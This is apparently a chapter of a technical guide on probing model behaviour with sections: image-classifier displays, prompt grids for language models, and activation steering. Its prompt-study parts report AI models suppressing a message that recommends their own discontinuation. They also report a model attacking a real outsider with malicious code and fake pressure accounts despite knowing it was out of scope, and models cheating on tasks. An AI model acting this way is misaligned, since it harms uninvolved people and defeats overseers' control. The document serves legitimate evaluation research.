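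A new photograph can lie outside the hull of the training set and still be like the training data. If both come from the same source, they are interchangeable, and a photograph removed from the training set would almost certainly lie outside the hull of the others too. A new frog photograph is outside the hull but inside the support, so classifying it isn't extrapolation by the definition used for sections.

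Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will perform on new data. Their result is still evidence against the idea that classifiers succeed by filling the gaps between training examples, if "between" means inside the hull. A tester therefore cannot use a hull test to separate realistic images from unrealistic ones.

### Curved displays

Flat sections soon leave the realistic images, so some methods use curved surfaces that follow these images. DeepView, which Alexander Schulz, Fabian Hinder and Barbara Hammer presented in 2020, starts with a set of real images and the classifier's outputs for them. It measures the distance between two images partly by how much the classifier's output changes between them. It then places the images on a flat map, with images that are close by this measure near each other.

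To colour the background of its map, DeepView learns a reverse mapping from map positions to images. It generates an image for each point on a grid, runs the classifier on it and colours the point by the predicted class. The map can show hundreds of real images at once with class regions around them, whereas a plane through three photographs shows only those three. A photograph whose marker differs in colour from its surroundings may be misclassified or mislabelled.

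DeepView's map is less exact than a section. Paiton and colleagues object that projections in general distort distances, can put different images in the same place and cannot be reversed exactly. DeepView approximates the reverse mapping, so the colour at a point shows the classifier's prediction for an image that the software generated there, which may be blurred or unrealistic. Looking at some of these generated images is therefore useful before trusting a class region that contains no real ones.

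An autoencoder offers a more direct way to make a curved section. This is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and then reconstructs the image from them. Shamir and colleagues use one to approximate the surface of natural images. They note that the list is typically 10 to 100 times shorter than the image, which for CIFAR-10 would mean roughly 30 to 300 numbers. If g is the part that reconstructs the image, a tester can vary one or two of these numbers, hold the others fixed and plot

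f(g(z))

This is an ordinary section through the combined function, but it traces a curve or curved surface through the space of images. The classifier's outputs are exact for the reconstructed images, but a combination of numbers far from those of real photographs may still produce an unrealistic image.

Staying near realistic images also has a drawback. If Shamir and colleagues are right that the shortest routes to another class run almost perpendicular to the surface of natural images, a display that follows the surface will miss most of those routes. It could show a photograph deep inside the "frog" region even though a change too small to see would make the classifier label it "bird".

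## Sections through the prompts of a language model

A tester who wants to take a section through the prompts of a language model has to define the axes first. A prompt is a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tester can change any pixel value of an image by a small amount, but there is no small step from "approve" to "deny", and replacing a token at random usually produces nonsense. Prompts also differ in length, so they do not all have the same number of inputs.

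The axes are factors, which are features of a prompt that the tester sets to chosen levels. Examples include the length of a document, an applicant's age in a loan request, and a warning that a human will review the model's work. The tester also chooses the wording for each level, which can affect the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the phrasing of a user's input affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

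### Filling a grid of prompts

Suppose a tester wants to know when a customer-service model grants refunds that the shop's rules forbid. The tester chooses one or two factors as the section variables, such as how angry the customer sounds and how much money is at stake. A template, called the section point, fixes everything else, including the instructions to the model, the rest of the customer's message and the model's settings. With three levels of anger and four amounts of money, the section is a grid of 12 cells.

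Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a refund the next. The tester therefore runs the model n times in each cell, counts the failures by a rule written in advance, and plots the failure rate p. The standard error of this rate, roughly how far it typically lies from the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A failure rate of 10% from 50 samples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the next cell has a rate of 20%, the difference between the two has a standard error of 7 points, so the apparent rise could easily be chance. Halving the standard errors takes four times as many samples. When there are no failures in 50 samples, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate could still be almost 6%.

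Running a single prompt more times reduces only the error due to the model's randomness. It doesn't show whether the result depends on the customer's name or the product in the template. To find out, the tester can write several versions of the template and spread the samples over them, though each plotted rate is then an average over several sections. Some cells need fewer samples than others. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps sampling where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

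### A fact hidden in a long document

The most familiar section through a language model is probably the heatmap from the "needle in a haystack" test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester hides a fact in a long text and asks the model about it. One axis is the length of the text and the other is the depth of the fact, from 0% at the beginning to 100% at the end. The colour of each cell shows how often the model answers correctly. The conditioning variables are everything else, such as the surrounding text and the wording of the fact and the question.

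*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes such a grid, with seven lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and eight depths. Each of the 56 cells has 200 samples, so the test takes 11,200 prompts, and no cell has a standard error above 3.5 points. The hidden fact is a seven-digit "special magic number", and the surrounding text is 15 neutral sentences repeated to fill the space.

The models in that experiment were trained on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The standard models found the number almost every time, at every depth, in texts up to this length. They failed completely from 16,000 tokens on, even with a technique for extending their range. Most of the failures on the map are therefore at lengths outside the support of the training data.

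Models built for long texts can answer correctly across the whole map. In *HISA* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was nearly perfect at every length and depth. The test still detected a fault when the researchers made the model select its text in large blocks to save computation. Accuracy fell noticeably, particularly for facts in the middle.

A heatmap can look more precise than it is. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), a company's description of its own models, reports a grid with 15 depths at each length but only three runs per cell. A model that fails 63% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all three runs, so a single perfect cell is weak evidence. Averages over many cells are more reliable. The four models in the card found 92% to 98% of the facts over all lengths and 88% to 94% at the greatest length. The card also notes that a model can recognise a planted fact as out of place, which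 makes the test less like ordinary reading.

### When the question and the fact share no words

In the magic-number test, the question repeats the words of the sentence that contains the answer, so a model can look for matching words without understanding much of the text. The test keeps this overlap fixed, so the heatmap doesn't show how much the result depends on it.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) took the section at a different point by removing the overlap in wording between the question and the text. In one example, a character in the text lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. Answering it requires the knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. With short texts, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, answered 99.3% of such questions correctly. At 32,000 tokens, it answered 69.7% correctly, and most of the other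 models fell below half of their short-text scores.

In a single model, accuracy on questions with word overlap stayed close to perfect up to 32,000 tokens, but accuracy on questions without it fell as the text grew longer. Length and word overlap therefore interact, as wind and solar radiation do in the ozone model.

Smaller models follow the same pattern. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more ordinary test that asks about a passage hidden among others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

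| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

As the prompt grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, both models lose about a tenth of their score on QA-1. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B loses half its score and Qwen3-4B loses 87%. The two tests differ in more than word overlap, so this comparison isolates the effect of overlap less well than the one on a single model in the original NoLiMa study. Both models are also much smaller than leading models, which would probably score higher.

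The same paper proposes a remedy that adjusts how the model handles word positions depending on the question. This raised the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The whole curve moves up, but the model still loses about half of its accuracy over this range.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. In some versions, the text contains a second fact that either agrees with common knowledge or contradicts it. The researchers measure length in characters because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. They build three random texts for each length so that the result doesn't depend on any one text.

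### Personal details in decision prompts

Factors can also describe a person. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote templates for 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, where "yes" was always good for the person. They filled in each template with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, which gives 135 versions per template and 9,450 prompts.

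The researchers read the model's probability of answering "yes" directly, so they did not need to sample repeatedly. They converted this probability into log odds and fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of age, gender and race. Without safeguards, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and people who were not white, and to disfavour people over 60. Stating in the prompt that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced these differences.

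The study used several templates, each a different section point, but all of them were short and similar in style. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions with prompts that added a company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and a requirement to accept only the best candidates. Simple instructions against bias had seemed to work in plainer prompts, but with these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men in all the models they tested.

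This is the same difficulty as with word overlap. A section along race or gender can be flat when the rest of the prompt is a simple template, but sloped when it is a realistic one. A tester who finds no effect with the simple template should try different fixed text before concluding that the model ignores race or gender.

### Varying many factors at once

Each added factor multiplies the number of cells, so a tester soon can't fill the whole grid. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, a model sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers call such behaviour unsanctioned, meaning that the model acts on its own in a way that people would disapprove of.

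Six of the factors were strategic, such as whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether someone was threatening to replace the model. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about consulting humans. Each factor had two to eight levels, so a workplace with all 12 factors has about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. That is about 2,400 samples for each model in each workplace, or one for every 3,000 combinations.

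They therefore chose the level of every factor at random for each prompt, independently of the others, and fitted an equation to the results:

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. F₁ to F₁₂ are the levels of the factors, the c's are their estimated effects, and b sets the overall rate. Changing the level of one factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the levels of the other factors. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%.

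The drawback of this shortcut is that the equation leaves out interactions between factors. If a threat of replacement affected a model only when it also had a conflicting goal, the equation would average the two cases and show a moderate effect both with and without the goal. To check a particular pair of factors, the tester can add an interaction term or test every combination of those two.

The strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, though individual models varied a lot.

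The study also addresses a problem with choosing the section point. In the first versions of the workplaces, the researchers usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. If a tester does this with a single prompt and then removes one factor from it, the measured failure rate will probably fall even if the factor has no effect, because part of the original rate was due to chance.

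Suppose, for example, that a model fails 5% of the time on each of 100 prompts, and a tester tries each prompt 20 times. There is an 80% chance that at least one prompt will show four or more failures, a rate of 20% or higher. If the tester picks that prompt, removes a threat from it and runs it again, the expected rate is 5%, so the threat seems to have caused the extra failures. Running the original prompt again with fresh samples would reveal the mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk by testing their changes to the scenarios on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. A lack-of-fit tour carries a similar risk, because it also selects points for their large errors.

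### Replaying a recorded incident

A tester can start from something a model did instead of inventing a template. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a test of models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network but had access to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project owned by a real person unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to press that person into accepting the code.

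*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) describes a replay of this case, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full report. During long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then applied up to 16 edits that made it clearer that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. For example, they added that the attack would have real-world consequences.

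Here, the section point is the recorded transcript and the section variable is the number of edits. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 edits in steps of two. Each run lasted up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's commands, so the model could not harm anyone.

The resulting section was flat. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs even with 16 edits, so the true rate is very likely above 88%. When the researchers added a separate passage that told the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

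The researchers took a second section through the same summaries, this time asking the model about the person and the rules of the test instead of letting it continue its task. The answers changed with the edits. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model therefore often attacked in situations where it gave the right answer when asked.

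Several other models showed the same gap, but its size depended on the wording of the question, just as changes to the fixed text altered the results in the other prompt studies. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the person was real, just three of the models showed a clear gap.

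Unlike most prompt grids, a section through a recorded transcript starts from an input that occurred. But even the summary with no edits differed slightly from the original, because the researchers had replaced misleading words such as "personas" with "people". Each additional edit moves the prompt further from the recorded case. To keep the prompts realistic, the researchers made sure all the edits were compatible with each other.

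The horizontal axis also groups different prompts together. At most levels, the researchers chose the edits at random, and there are 12,870 ways to choose eight edits out of 16. A point in the middle of the curve therefore estimates an average over many possible prompts, most of which nobody tried. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, which attacked even with all the edits in place. For a model whose attack rate fell, the curve would not show which edits lowered it.

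Because a replay covers only one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 other simulated hacking tasks to see whether the behaviour was more general. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The other five models did so in 7% or fewer, though some of them often suspected they were in a test of their behaviour. Anthropic also edited and reran a transcript from an earlier incident of its own.

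### Impossible combinations and real frequencies

Social scientists met many of these problems before language models existed. In a common kind of survey experiment, respondents judge invented people whose features the researchers vary at random. If they combine the features freely, some of the invented people will be impossible. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) asked Americans to choose between imaginary immigrants and excluded combinations such as a doctor who had never been to college.

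A tester can exclude impossible prompts in the same way, but the factors in the remaining prompts are no longer independent. In the survey, the doctors all have some higher education, while the cleaners may have any level of education. If respondents prefer doctors, part of the reason may be the doctors' education. So the researchers have to compare doctors with cleaners at levels of education that both can have.

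Some of the possible combinations are much rarer than others in reality. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out that most conjoint experiments still give them all about the same weight. They recommend choosing or weighting the combinations according to their real frequency, because the average effect of a feature can depend on how the combinations are weighted.

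The same weighting works for a prompt grid. Suppose a company tests a contract-review model by measuring how often it misses an important clause at four document lengths, and the company's website rejects files longer than 200 pages.

| Length of contract | Failure rate | Share of real use | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 pages | 2% | 70% | 1.4 points |
| 6 to 30 pages | 4% | 25% | 1.0 points |
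| 31 to 200 pages | 6% | 5% | 0.3 points |
| Over 200 pages | 60% | 0% | 0 points |

The plain average of the four rates is 18%, but the weighted average is 2.7%. Almost all of the difference comes from documents that no customer can submit. The plain average depends on which lengths the tester chose, so it does not estimate what customers will experience.

The weighted average can change quickly if usage changes. If the company removed the limit and 1% of contracts were then longer than 200 pages, the average would rise to 3.3%. A share of zero is also less certain when it comes from a sample of records than from a rule. If none of 1,000 recorded contracts is over 200 pages, the true share could still be 0.3%, which would add about 0.2 points.

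Knowing the shares also helps the tester decide where to collect samples. With 50 samples in each of the four cells, the weighted average has a standard error of 1.6 points. Dividing the same 200 samples in proportion to real use reduces it to 1.1 points. But the rarest situations then get few samples or none, so this plan suits estimating the overall rate but not drawing the whole section.

For unwanted behaviour, the shares are usually unknown. AISI notes that this research is often criticised because testers deliberately search for the behaviour, which leaves its prevalence in real use unclear. In the factor study, Järviniemi and colleagues concentrated on how much each factor changes the rate of the behaviour, mainly because such changes help to distinguish between explanations of it. These relative effects don't show how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

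### Showing nearby real prompts

A section through a statistical model can show nearby observations, but a prompt grid normally contains only the tester's own prompts. No published tool seems to add nearby real prompts to a section, so a tester would have to build one.

Public chat logs could supply the prompts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 language models, and *WildChat* (2024) contains a million conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to share them. Both mostly record people typing into a chat window, so they are unlikely to include much that resembles a model working alone for hours on a company's network. Those uses would require other evidence, such as AISI's analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use, or a company's private records.

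The tester would also need a distance between texts. The usual method is to have another neural network, an embedding model, turn each text into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. If a and b are the lists for two texts, a common distance is

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance d is zero when the lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The tester could use d in the earlier similarity score, max(0, 1 − d/σ), and show beside each cell the real prompts that score above zero.

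The result depends on how the lists represent the text. If they count words, the distance between "delete the old logs" and "do not delete the old logs" is only 0.18, because the two instructions have four words in common. The distance between "delete the old logs" and "remove outdated log files" is 1, the largest possible with word counts, because they have no words in common. Counting words therefore puts an instruction closer to its opposite than to another instruction that means the same thing.

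An embedding model trained on pairs of texts with the same meaning would probably put the equivalent instruction much closer. It might also put the opposite one close, because both are about deleting logs. Another embedding model might group texts by topic, language or length. Distances from different models are also on different scales, so a threshold σ that works for one model may include everything or nothing with another. Before relying on such a display, a tester should read some of the prompts and check whether the same ones appear with a second embedding model.

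Long prompts make this harder. In the AISI replay, the instruction not to attack took up a few lines of a summary several pages long. Those lines would probably change the list of numbers very little, yet they reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%. Two prompts can therefore be neighbours by this distance even though the model responds to them very differently.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by measuring the distance between prompts on the factors in the grid. A person or another language model reads each real prompt and records its level on every factor. The tester can then require exact matches or use the Gower distance, as for a table with categorical inputs. The number of real prompts in each cell also gives the usage shares for the weighted average. A cell with no prompts is an empty region, at least in the logs.

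This method misses any feature that the tester did not define as a factor. Two prompts can match on document length and word overlap but differ in language, subject and tone, which are like the hidden inputs in a large statistical model. The tester can match on the factors first and then rank the matches by text distance. If the closest match is still an obviously different kind of request, the cell probably has no real support.

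## Sections through a network's internal activations

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, each token has 2,048 of them. We can treat the later layers as a separate model, with these activations as inputs and the probabilities of the next token as outputs.

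An activation can change by any amount, unlike the wording of a prompt, so a section can again follow a line or plane, as it can for images, and can extrapolate. The support is the set of natural activations, those that real text produces, and most points in the space are far from it.

### Steering along a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, v the direction and f the rest of the network, the tester records

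f(h + α·v)

as α grows. The section variable is α, and h fixes where the section lies, so each prompt gives a different section.

According to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), the usual way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. This requires labelled prompts and a search for the best layer. The tester can then vary a concept inside the model and leave the prompt unchanged, whereas a prompt grid requires rewording it.

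*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The researchers scaled the direction v to length 1 and added α·v to the activations at layer 40 for every token. The model always output its most likely next token, so any difference between two responses came only from α. They also ran the model with α = 0 as a control, because their software might not have reproduced the original responses exactly even without steering.

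For a long response, such a curve is only approximately a section, because once steering changes one word, the later activations differ due to both the steering itself and the changed text.

### A straight line between two estimates

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the effect of steering is easy to see. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so the researchers could read its estimates of the mean and spread from its output.

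They recorded last-layer activations for lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100. The activations lay along a smooth curve. To move the model's estimate from 300 to 500, the standard method goes halfway along a straight line towards 700:

h + 0.5 × (average activation at 700 − average activation at 300)

The predicted mean moved towards 500 along the straight line, but the distribution became much wider and lost its shape. When the researchers followed a curve fitted through the natural activations instead, the mean moved and the standard deviation stayed close to 100. A tester who plotted only the mean along the straight line would have missed the change in the distribution's width and shape.

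Wide predictions can occur naturally. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The straight line may therefore pass close to activations that the model produces when its evidence conflicts, though it leaves the set of activations for steady lists with a standard deviation of 100. A tester has to decide which real inputs to compare a steered activation with before calling it unnatural.

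### Straight and curved paths compared

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) measured the difference on several tasks. In four of the tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had to count forward through weekdays, months, letters or ages, answering questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the layer 28 activations over all the prompts with that answer. The averages formed rings for weekdays and months, and open curves for letters and ages.

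The two paths from a starting average h₀ to a final average h₁ are

straight: (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

curved: s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. The function s is a smooth curve fitted through the averages, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two ends along it.

On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, Tuesday and Friday are 154° apart. The midpoint between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre and 0.8 to 1.2 radii from every day. It would pass a convex-hull test, although no natural activation is near it.

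The researchers placed 50 points on each path, substituted them into 16 prompts and averaged the outputs. The probability moved through neighbouring answers along the curved path, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but jumped between non-neighbouring answers along the straight path. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

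To measure how unnatural an output distribution p was, they compared it with the closest distribution q on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs:

distance = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

The distance is zero when p and q are identical. The table gives the total over the 50 points.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
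| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path's total is about 2.8 times as large on average, but its distance from natural outputs varies a lot between tasks. Per point, the distance is 0.27 for ages (a 76% overlap with the closest natural output) but only 0.02 for weekdays (a 98% overlap). The measure also doesn't account for jumps. If the output switched from Tuesday to Friday in one step, the outputs before and after the switch would both count as natural.

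Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a sequence of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the fitted curve. For weekdays, they matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

The pattern held in two dimensions. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048-word random walks over it. Moving along one direction of a surface fitted to the activations changed the predicted position in that direction and left its position in the other direction almost unchanged. In a separate network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, following the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill, while following the straight path produced blurred cars and then a jump.

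In the language-model comparison, the two paths differed in more than shape. The researchers replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 components that varied most and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the straight path's extra distance may therefore come from the information lost in the replacement. Testing a straight path within the same 64 components would separate this effect from the effect of shape. Shape probably does matter, because Sarfati and colleagues still got distorted distributions when they added their straight-line direction to each prompt's own activation.

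To use a curved path, the tester must also know how the natural states are arranged. Days and ages have an obvious order, and the model's answer names the state directly. Nobody yet knows what curve to fit for concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

### Departures that change nothing

Moving away from a network's natural activations doesn't always make a result wrong. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones.

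Grant and colleagues first show that departures from the natural activations are hard to avoid. Besides steering, researchers often use patching, in which they replace some of an activation's numbers with the corresponding numbers from another input's activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Each value is ordinary but the combination is not, as with the six-year-old smoker. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape patching always stays inside is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also tested three common kinds of intervention on language models, including adding a difference of averages, and all three moved activations away from the natural ones.

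Their formal condition for a harmless departure v is that it belongs to the behavioural null-space:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Here ψ is the rest of the network and X is a set of activations. In other words, adding v to any activation in X leaves the output unchanged. For example, if the later layers use only the sum of an activation's first two numbers, a tester can add 50 to the first and subtract 50 from the second without changing the output, even if natural values never exceed 1.

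Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim the tester wants to support. A departure that doesn't affect the final output is harmless to a claim about that output. But it may still change a layer in between, in which case it isn't harmless to a claim about how that layer works.

### Pathways that act only under intervention

A harmful departure can activate a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway and give an example small enough to check by hand. The network receives four numbers and computes three units:

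unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The steering direction is the average activation for A minus the average for B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
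| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both B activations to class A, as intended. The first changes class entirely through unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Its section along α is flat up to α = 2/3 and then rises, but the curve does not show that natural activations never reach class A through unit 3. The second changes class through unit 1, which a natural A activation also uses. Steering it further activates unit 3 as well, from α = 4/3.

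Grant and colleagues then move the steered activation to the closest point on the line between the two natural A activations. The score falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused the change of class. This is weaker evidence than the inactive unit, because the correction replaces one unnatural point with another. The closest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't put it in class A.

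The network can also classify the same steered activation differently in different contexts. An extended version of the example adds a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. The network classifies the first steered activation as A when this number is below 0.75 and as C when it is higher. With natural activations, the number must exceed 1.25 to produce C. Grant and colleagues use the term "dormant change" for a departure from natural activations that has an effect in some contexts but not in others. They consider it infeasible to test every context, and recommend trying several and reporting how far the intervention departs from natural activations.

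### Training interventions to stay close

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose applies to interventions that a tester trains. In one such method, an algorithm learns which directions in the activations carry a particular variable, so that the tester can swap its value between inputs. The standard training objective checks only whether the network then gives the expected output, which it may do through unnatural activations. They add a penalty:

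L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the activation after the intervention, and h* is the average of natural activations in which the variables have the intended values. The first term penalises the distance between ĥ and h*, and the second penalises the difference in their directions.

On simulated data with ten classes, replacing the standard objective with a version of this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another, from 0.032 to 0.007. The interventions produced the expected output at least 99.7% of the time under either objective. Over 30 training runs, interventions that stayed closer to the natural activations also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of the penalty reduced the departure from natural activations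 without lowering accuracy.

The tester needs natural examples with the intended combination of values, and these may not exist for the most interesting combinations. The penalty also reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. A fixed steering direction involves no training, so the tester has to rely on checks.

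### Checks on a steered activation

Three checks are cheap enough to run at every point of a steering path.

| Check | What the tester computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | Length of the steered activation divided by that of the original | A change of direction that keeps the length |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between the two | A change of length, or a small turn towards an empty region |
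| Distance to recorded activations | Distance to the closest natural activation on record | A short step that activates a hidden pathway |

The first two checks can fail together, as in the example of the weekday ring. Suppose the ring has a radius of 1 and all its activations share a component of length 10 at right angles to it. A natural activation then has a length of 10.05, and the empty centre of the ring has a length of 10. Moving from any day to the centre gives a norm ratio and a cosine similarity of 0.995, while two natural activations on opposite sides of the ring have a cosine similarity of only 0.98. The centre therefore looks normal by both measures. The distance check would flag it as unusual, because it is one radius away from every day.

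The numbers are hard to interpret without the natural range for the same layer. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) steered a network that plans short round trips through a set of points, and compared each steered activation with its original.

| Steering strength | Norm ratio | Cosine similarity | Size of push relative to activation |
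|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.987 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.968 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.896 | 0.50 |

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a range for the language model Gemma 3. Over 3,000 trials, natural activations at the same position mostly had cosine similarities between 0.997 and 1 with each other, so 0.896 would be far outside the range. In the routing network, the activations of randomly chosen unvisited points had an average similarity of only about 0.4 between problems, so 0.896 may be unremarkable there.

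High similarity to the undisturbed activations doesn't show what an intervention will do. In the Gemma experiment, the researchers patched activations at two neighbouring positions, both with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the undisturbed activations. Patching at one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the other restored none.

The multiple α has no natural scale. Sarfati and colleagues note that small values may do almost nothing and large ones can break the model. One answer is to base the scale on the model's own activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes rescaling a steering direction to the size of the change in activation between a shuffled prompt and the correct version. It also compares the direction with others of equal length, including a random one.

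Askari and colleagues also tested random directions, which left the routing network's decision unchanged. The size of the push alone is therefore unlikely to explain the steering direction's effect. This test doesn't rule out a hidden pathway along the steering direction, because a random direction would probably miss it, just as random sections through images usually miss the nearest class boundary.

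A tester can also plot a model's behavior against how far steering moves its activations from their usual values. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) does this for a model that sometimes cheats on tasks instead of solving them. The horizontal axis shows the average push per token, measured relative to the distribution of unsteered activations, and the vertical axes show the rates of cheating and of solving. The horizontal positions are approximate because the researchers measured the push in only five runs per setting. Showing both rates helps to distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that can no longer do the task.

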